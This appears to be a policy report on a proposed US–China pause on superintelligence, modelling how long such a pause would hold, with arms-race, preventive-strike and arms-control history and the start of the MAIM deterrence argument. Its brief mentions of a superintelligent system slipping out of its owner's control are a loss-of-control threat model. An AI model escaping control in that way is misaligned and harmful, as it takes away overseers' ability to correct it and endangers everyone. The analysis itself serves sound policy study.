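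The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, on the view that people can slow it down but not prevent it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI advance under a shared limit until 2035, pause at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its compute and trains models only in data centres that the other's inspectors can audit. Developers publish their research, which makes cheating easier to spot and leaves less to gain from secret discoveries.

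Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. According to the post, a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The post gives this as one reason not to pause for too long, along with the tendency of agreements between rivals to collapse and the prospect that better chips will eventually let small facilities train dangerous systems. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, gives its authors' odds of something like Plan A happening as 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does happen.

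### Why a six-month lead buys a year

Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If a is the speed of its own research, G the gap between the two, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then

follower's speed = a + δG

Suppose the leader is 6 units ahead and both countries advance by 1 unit a month. The follower gets 0.2 units from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, until only its own slow research is left. It closes the first half of the gap in under four months but needs more than eight for the second half. The total is

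(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) = ln(5)/0.133 ≈ 12 months

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as compute grows and models improve. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. Gan took a six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from these estimates as inputs, and worked backwards to find that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress depends on the leader.

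A leader that paused alone would therefore have at most a year before the follower overtook it. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent in a race, 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 2.3 per cent if both countries pause for 36 months. These figures build on the AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk. They also assume that the first country to reach top-expert AI ends the danger from the other country's systems. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause rises from 7 to 79 per cent.

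### When both sides would sign and comply

Gan then asks whether each country would keep to a joint pause or advance in secret. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what follows is worth another 4. The countries split control equally if both pause or both race, and a country whose breakout goes unanswered gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoffs are:

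- cooperate (C): 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- unanswered breakout (T): 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- race (R): 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- wait while the rival advances (S): 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 1.0. Monitoring gives the victim of a breakout a chance to restart its own programme. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The victim has to act within its response window, w, the time before it loses its position because of the breakout. At the start of the pause, w is the 12 months the follower needs to catch up.

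A country that cheats gains 0.7 over cooperating if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival finds out in time. It breaks even when the chance of timely detection is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 per cent, and any higher chance deters cheating. The threshold is this low because a country loses about twice as much if it is caught as it gains if it succeeds.

Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a breakout, in findings per month. The chance of exposing it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so monitoring deters a breakout when

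m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. Each unit of m costs a country η, which Gan sets at 27, and the agreement is worth 1.5 more than racing. Both countries therefore accept only if

m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556

The two conditions are compatible only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

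At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. That level deters a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but not one that thinks it can hide unusually well. A government that put its chance of being caught at 20 per cent would expect a payoff of 2.76 from cheating and would cheat. More monitoring would help, but even if the countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on it, a breakout at the start would still succeed about half the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains.

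### How growing compute shortens the window

During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the follower stays six months behind. But companies keep adding chips to serve customers and study safety. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the pace of research. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and takes less time to reach the frozen frontier.

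| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement is still worth having at month 18 but not at month 24. The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Unlike the shifts in power that Powell described, this one leaves the visible balance unchanged and increases only the capacity for a breakout, so a government that watched the gap in capability would see no warning.

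An inspection standard that is adequate at first can also become inadequate. If inspectors took 10 months to expose a breakout, the leader could respond in time to one that began at the start of the pause. But if the breakout began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader in 8.61 months, before the inspectors exposed it.

### What moves the date

Gan varied the assumptions one at a time, for a planned pause of 36 months.

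| Change | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never starts |

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In the simulation, this cuts the risk during a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game makes cooperation worth 2.6. This weakens the temptation to cheat and lets the countries pay for more monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then enough.

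If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds for as long as the model applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the pause is scheduled to end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, but they never have more than 12.

A follower with as much compute as the leader does not rely on diffusion, so its progress does not slow as it closes the gap. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

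If the two countries are also equal in capability, a breakout puts the cheater ahead immediately. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes a 12-month lead, the agreement holds until month 12.4, and if it takes an 18-month lead, until month 22.8.

This is a problem for Plan A because the plan would narrow the gap between the two countries. Public research and the wide spread of AI would let Chinese developers catch up, and *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China might sign partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. Forethought's critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), adds that China would nearly catch up in compute too. The terms that attract China would therefore give both sides less time to respond.

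### How much weight the date can bear

The exact date means little, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and there is no evidence for what values to give survival and control. The payoffs also make the danger milder than in Gan's simulations. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let its rival win than restart and enter a race with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. The agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

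A much smaller danger does not help either. If a race carries a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader's threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, so the countries will not pay for much monitoring. The agreement fails almost at once, and even at half the monitoring cost it lasts only 5.3 months.

Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen frontier is enough to win. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start and meets no response for three years overtakes that frontier. But the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6, because the follower's research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The game therefore fits a world where even a temporary lead is dangerous, perhaps because a state could use it for a cyberattack or military strike. If all that matters is who reaches top-expert AI first, the follower has much less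 reason to break out.

The leader might cheat too, and Gan fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months. This assumption favours the agreement, because growing compute would also help a secret programme in the leading country. If the follower's time to respond starts at 12 months and shrinks in the same way, the agreement fails at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. If the leader's likely share of control from a race is 55 per cent instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement holds only until month 10.8.

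The price of monitoring covers only the resources it uses. It leaves out the harm to a state's security from what inspectors learn, which Coe and Vaynman described. If that harm were as large as the cost of the inspections, the effective price would double and the agreement could never start. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, but a false alarm could restart a race between two countries that were both complying.

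Even when every condition holds, signing does not guarantee restraint, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as it did in the RAND coordination game.

Finally, the model's pause comes earlier in AI development than Plan A's. Gan's leader pauses when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and the model ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Plan A pauses at about the point where the model ends, so a breakout would lead towards superintelligence, which the model does not cover. The 12-month catch-up time is an estimate made in 2026, and nobody knows what it would be in 2035.

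### What a cap on compute growth would change

The window shrinks only because compute grows, so an agreement could also limit the growth. The effect is easiest to calculate for two equal countries that need a 12-month lead to win. If γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half that of compute, Gan's formula for the last month at which the agreement holds is

(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1)/(e^(6.89γ) − 1)]

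Holding the initial window at 12 months and the other assumptions fixed, slower growth gives these dates:

| Compute doubles every | Growth per year | Agreement holds until month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | 12 |
| 12 months | 100% | 22 |
| 18 months | 59% | 31 |
| 36 months | 26% | 60 |
| No growth | 0% | no limit |

Plan A already assumes slower growth than Gan does. According to figures Forethought quotes from the plan, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only by 26 to 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040. The agreement would last for the whole five-year pause if compute grew by 26 per cent a year, but would fail before the end of the second year if it grew by 100 per cent.

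These dates still assume a 12-month window when the pause begins, and the earlier growth makes that doubtful. By Forethought's count, compute would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up a runaway cycle of AI improving AI about fivefold. A cycle that would otherwise take a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cap that began in 2035 could not restore the lost time, so to protect the response window, the cap would have to start soon after the countries signed.

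A cap would also have to place little burden on countries that comply. Suppose it lowers a country's payoff from complying with the pause but leaves the payoffs from cheating and racing unchanged. In Gan's game, a reduction of about 0.24, a sixth of what each country gains from the agreement, is enough to stop the agreement from starting even with a 12-month window. Cheating becomes more tempting, and the countries are willing to fund less monitoring. Much of Plan A's appeal, including an economy that doubles in size every year, depends on growing compute.

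Forethought suggests banning the construction of new data centres and chip factories at first and letting capability rise slowly through better software. If this proved unsafe, the countries could add compute later, but giving up compute they had already built would be very hard. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that large models with human-readable reasoning are probably safer than small ones without it. A cap would also make any hidden stock of chips larger relative to the declared stock than under Plan A.

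A limit on chips does not stop the growth of knowledge either. Under Plan A, researchers may keep discovering and publishing new methods, while the countries jointly decide which are too dangerous to use. A cheater could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. Gan's model does not include these unused methods, so it probably overstates how much a cap on compute alone would achieve.

Plan A deals with the problem by making new compute easy to destroy. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, and each might also hold switches that could disable the other's chips. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy its new compute, which should return both to roughly where they were. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

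Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own, along with the factories and robots that could rebuild them. It would also fall further behind, from more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040 to about a tenth as much once both sides had lost their new data centres and brought older chips out of storage. In Gan's game, the victim of a breakout responds because it prefers racing to waiting. Here the victim may prefer racing on with its data centres intact to destroying the other side's, in which case the threat is not credible. With a cap, there would be less new compute to destroy.

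## The historical record of arms races, preventive attacks and arms control

Gan's model and Plan A both depend on guesses about what governments do when a rival arms or cheats. Governments have faced such rivals many times, over battleships, missiles and biological weapons. Political scientists have used this record to test whether arms races lead to war and what happens when a state attacks a rival's weapons programme. The history of treaties is harder to quantify, but it gives a fair idea of which limits states can verify and how they evade them.

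### Do arms races lead to war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to see which became wars. To decide whether an arms race had come first, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each power's arms spending, took the rate of growth before the dispute, and multiplied the two powers' rates together to get a score. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with high scores (82 per cent), but only 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent). Wallace concluded that arms races are at the very least an early warning of war.

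Critics soon found problems with this unusually stark result. Most of Wallace's 26 wars come from the two world wars, because he split each of them into separate disputes between pairs of countries. He counted the Soviet attack on Japan in 1945 as one such dispute, although it came at the end of a war already under way. Countries that entered the same war for the same reasons are not independent evidence. The index also multiplies the two rivals' growth rates, so a one-sided build-up can score higher than a real race. If one power's spending grows by 20 per cent and its rival's by 2 per cent, the product is 40, but if both grow by 6 per cent, it is only 36.

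Diehl (1983), in an article also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the finding using a different measure and disputes from 1816 to 1970. War followed 3 of the 13 disputes that came after an arms race (23 per cent) and 9 of the other 73 (12 per cent). This gap could easily arise by chance. But Diehl's figures do not show that arms races are harmless, because 3 wars in only 13 disputes is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 5 and 54 per cent.

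Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by combining the rival measures and lists of disputes. In one test, which used Diehl's measure on 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race escalated to war (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 per cent). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 10,000. Most later work starts from a result of roughly this size. The association is much weaker than the one Wallace found, since nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars were not preceded by an arms race.

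All three studies looked only at disputes, which makes it hard to tell from them whether arming deters, because deterrence has already partly failed by the time a dispute begins. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals arm against each other and 100 do not. Arming makes the first group cautious, so only 10 pairs get into a dispute, but these are the hardest cases and 3 go to war. In the second group, 40 pairs get into a dispute and 4 go to war. A study of disputes would find that arming triples the chance of war, from 10 to 30 per cent, even though it prevented one war.

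In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified arms races among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than those that did not, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arming deterred. The researchers also found no deterrent effect when they used a selection model, which estimates what leads rivals into a dispute separately from what turns a dispute into a war. This is the best statistical evidence against the idea that arming keeps the peace.

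This correlation still does not show that arming causes war, because states also arm when they expect to fight. Suppose 50 disputes involve bitter enemies, who go to war over 30 per cent of them, and another 200 involve milder rivals, who go to war over 5 per cent. Arming does not change either rate. The bitter enemies armed before 40 of their disputes and the milder rivals before 20 of theirs. In these invented figures, war follows 22 per cent of the disputes preceded by an arms race and 6 per cent of the others, even though arming has no effect. These percentages are close to what Sample found.

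Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing rivals with similar histories, but they cannot remove it, because governments act on intelligence and private fears that no dataset records. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that the field should work out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious.

An average can also hide opposite effects. Military budgets combine spending on submarines that guarantee retaliation with spending on tanks massed for an invasion, though on Jervis's account these should have very different consequences. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito used a formal model to argue that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. A reply, *Arms Races and War Initiation*, showed that their result depends on questionable assumptions about when a state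 would launch a nuclear attack. The statistics therefore give a government reason to doubt that arming will calm a rival, but it cannot use them to identify which kinds of arms are dangerous.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Most of the evidence on preventive attacks comes from nuclear weapons programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Serious consideration meant that a leader or cabinet-level official authorised force, asked another country for help with a strike, or argued for one in private.

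In later work, Fuhrmann and Kreps count 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007, most of them during wars already under way. Allied forces repeatedly hit a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in the 1991 Gulf War. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they count only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel: on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. This count leaves out American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, after the Gulf War but while its disputes were unresolved.

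Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes seven pairs of attacker and target, apart from Iran, in which a government considered striking a state without nuclear weapons but didn't. John F. Kennedy's administration considered using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. Governments have also considered attacking states that already had nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did when it considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during their 1969 border crisis.

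States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had a history of violent conflict with the target, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies clashed. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own cases, in which American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and Indian officials feared condemnation. One likely explanation is that most of the actual strikes took place during wars, when the attacker had already accepted the consequences of fighting.

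In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme less likely than the news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and Iran had spread its facilities over many sites. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined in. By then Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes twice, in April and October 2024, so they had the history of violence that their theory requires. Spreading out the facilities did not prevent the attack. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig compiled preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and found a rising trend, with assassination the most common method, ahead of air strikes, sabotage and cyberattacks.

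Osirak is the best-known case among scholars for judging whether preventive attacks work. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi reactor, which France had supplied and international inspectors monitored. France then declined to continue helping Iraq's nuclear programme. Defenders of the raid consider it a success because Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and judged the Israeli raid less favourably. Iraq had meant to learn from the reactor, which was better suited to research than to producing plutonium for bombs, and it had no organised weapons programme when Israel struck. The raid led it to start one in secret. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein increased the scientists and money at the main nuclear site tenfold. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but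 by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Only the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb but also made one more likely. Suppose that without a raid, a state has a 30 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, which would take 8 years. After a raid, it is certain to start one, but the programme takes 12 years. The raid then cuts the chance that the state has a bomb after 10 years from 30 per cent to zero, but raises the chance after 15 years from 30 per cent to 100 per cent. The attacker gains only if it uses the delay to change what the target wants, or is willing to attack again.

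In a policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may give up after an attack. One that can already produce its own nuclear material can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. The hypothesis is plausible, but the brief counts only three attacks aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme. If it is right, an attacker does best by striking early, but that is when the threat is least certain and other governments are least likely to accept the justification. An opinion article published during the 2025 war, *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, applied the lesson of Osirak to Iran, but it was a forecast written too early to count as evidence.

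### What states agreed to limit

Rivals have also limited their weapons by treaty. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which covered missile defences, and an interim agreement on the missiles themselves. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed as the Cold War ended.

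| Agreement | What it limited | How states checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Open sources, naval attachés and spies | Battleship limits largely held until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Launcher limits held, but both sides added warheads |
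| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | The Soviet Union built one illegal radar; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Exchanges of data, inspections and satellites | Both sides met the main limits; New START expired in February 2026 |
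| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |

Negotiators tended to limit what they could see, and states then competed in what the treaties left out. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not restrict the number of cruisers, so the naval powers built large ones, and Japan and Italy made some of theirs heavier than they admitted. SALT I capped launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union kept fitting several warheads to each missile. A limit on AI chips could similarly push developers towards better algorithms.

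Checks on compliance with nuclear arms treaties grew more intrusive over time. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that Soviet negotiators rejected inspections under SALT I for fear of spying, so each side relied on satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. Under the INF Treaty and START, each side declared where its missiles were, and inspectors visited those sites to count and measure them. The inspectors did not search for secret sites, which each side still looked for with satellites and spies.

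Inspectors sometimes had to answer a narrow question without learning anything more. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it did not ban. The missiles carried different warheads, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons the warheads gave off. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off calls for this kind of solution.

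The Biological Weapons Convention had no system for verifying compliance. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared plague, anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

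Inspections might not have prevented this, because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and a small laboratory can produce a dangerous quantity. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would miss cheaters while exposing commercial and defence secrets. This case is the most worrying of the historical cases for AI because the banned activity looked like ordinary research and was done by people in ordinary institutions.

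### Finding cheating in time

No treaty offers certainty that a party will catch every violation, and American officials settled on a more modest standard. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Ronald Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". The next administration applied the same test to START. As a condition, it reads:

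time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation gives an advantage

The right side corresponds to the response window in Gan's model, which was long for nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union had hidden 100 missiles beyond the 1,600 missiles and bombers that START allowed, its force would have been about 6 per cent larger, and American submarines at sea could still have destroyed Soviet cities. Because of those submarines, a cheater would have needed years of secret production to change the balance, which gave inspectors time.

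The ABM Treaty is one case where the test worked. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The radar was still years from completion. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989, then agreed to tear the radar down.

The INF Treaty shows that detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, even though inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied the accusation and deployed the missile anyway, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Detection under the Biological Weapons Convention was far worse, with a delay of more than 15 years. The West escaped serious harm partly because its nuclear forces would have deterred a biological attack.

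### Strength and agreement together

States have rarely had to choose between strength and agreement, because strength often made agreement possible. At the Washington conference the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, about half of them still under construction. Britain and Japan had good reason to accept, because the United States could afford to outbuild them both. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams and knew how far its negotiators would give way.

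The nuclear agreements depended on a different kind of strength, the ability to retaliate after an attack. In the 1950s the United States had a large nuclear lead and little interest in limits that would have ended it. By the early 1970s both sides had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. Each could then accept a cap on launchers without fearing for its survival. The ABM Treaty went further by protecting the other side's ability to retaliate, which made sense only once both governments had accepted that they could not win. Fujimoto and Benz give a similar account of the Cold War, in which the search for an advantage created so much instability that the two sides turned to arms control.

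The INF Treaty is often cited as evidence that a state should build up its arms to get its rival to negotiate. From the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there and offered at the same time to negotiate. When the first of them arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate the whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

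Supporters of the American missile deployment argue that without it the Soviet Union would have had no reason to make concessions. Sceptics point out that Soviet leaders refused to make any for years, even as the missiles arrived, and changed course only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, wanting to cut military spending and end the confrontation. The timing supports the sceptics. But Gorbachev could not have negotiated the removal of American missiles that had never been deployed, so the deployment probably shaped the deal even if it did not cause the change of policy.

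The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a ban on missiles that carry several warheads. The United States began to deploy them in 1970, partly to make sure it could overwhelm any Soviet defences. During the SALT talks, each side proposed a ban that suited itself. The American proposal would have required inspections and banned testing, which the Soviet Union had not yet done. The Soviet proposal would have allowed testing but banned production and deployment, where the United States was ahead. Neither side accepted the other's proposal, and within a few years the Soviet Union had deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles. Because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, American planners then worried that a first strike could destroy their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences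 earlier.

The cause is disputed here too. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary in the late 1970s, argued that the Soviet Union built when the United States built and also when it cut. If so, American restraint would have gained nothing. Nobody can check this, because the United States did not hold back. The two cases differ in that NATO announced its missiles together with an offer to limit them, and kept the offer open after the missiles arrived. That fits Schelling's point that a threat works only if the other side expects to be spared when it complies, though two cases cannot prove it.

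### What nuclear verification suggests for AI

Baker asks whether states could verify compliance with an agreement on AI as they have with agreements on nuclear weapons. Baker considers the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips, and assumes that mechanisms built into the chips could help show what they were doing. Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, each of the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than one that states have already managed in the nuclear case.

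Nuclear arms control has worked better than its reputation suggests. Baker compares three types of agreement, covering the spread of nuclear weapons, the size of the superpowers' arsenals and nuclear tests, and finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each type. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, at first checked only the facilities that governments declared. No state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared facility, but Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret ones that the inspectors missed. After Iraq's programme was discovered, governments negotiated additional protocols that let inspectors visit almost any location. The IAEA still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies about where to look.

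Random sampling makes it easier to check declared data centres than to find undeclared ones, which sampling cannot detect. If a state has tampered with 1 per cent of its declared chips, an inspector who examines about 230 of them at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with, however many thousands there are in total. (The chance of missing them all is 0.99²³⁰, or about 10 per cent.) The IAEA works to a similar standard of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive nuclear material.

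Baker expects three main objections to inspections of AI. Chip users will worry that inspections could expose their secrets, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were, and researchers could develop ways to check chips without revealing the data on them. Inspections will also cost money and interrupt work, but Baker roughly estimates that they would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Finally, governments will lack laws and precedents, but every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried.

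This last recommendation is the most useful for a government that doubts an agreement is possible now, because the government can prepare for one without giving up its own programme. The overall comparison is weaker. Baker calls a difficulty manageable if at least one nuclear system overcame something as hard, but an AI agreement might face all the difficulties together, and quickly. The good record also rests on few tests. Neither superpower is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed, so nobody knows how reliably the other would have caught it. States also tend to sign agreements they think they can check, so the treaties on record are a selected sample, as Wallace's disputes were. They probably make arms control look easier than it would be for a technology that states have not yet agreed to limit.

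Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful than Baker about the tools available today. Drawing on an article by Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison, they list three ways AI differs from nuclear weapons: private companies lead its development, its products are digital, and it advances faster than diplomats negotiate. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and by then missiles with multiple warheads had already made it outdated. AI developers release several generations of models in the same amount of time.

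Experts from rival countries can measure a missile's length, weight and neutron signature and agree on what the readings mean. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure the harm an AI model could do. Researchers are trying to work this out by studying the inside of the model, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. Chips are more like missiles because inspectors can count them, but a count does not show what the chips are doing.

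## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project as a deterrent

A state that cannot tell what a rival's chips are doing may still be able to disrupt them. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that the threat of disruption could deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. MAIM could begin without a treaty, whereas Plan A would rely on threats against data centres only to enforce one.

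### The argument and the proposal

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in a reply to its critics:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by overcoming their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, every other state would be in danger too. Rivals will therefore see such a project as a threat to their survival.
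2. AI projects are easy to disrupt. They need huge data centres that are hard to put underground, most developers have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
3. Rivals will therefore threaten to disrupt a project that seems close to giving its owner dominance, and will act if the threat fails.
4. A state that expects this has less to gain from a bid for dominance, so it holds back.

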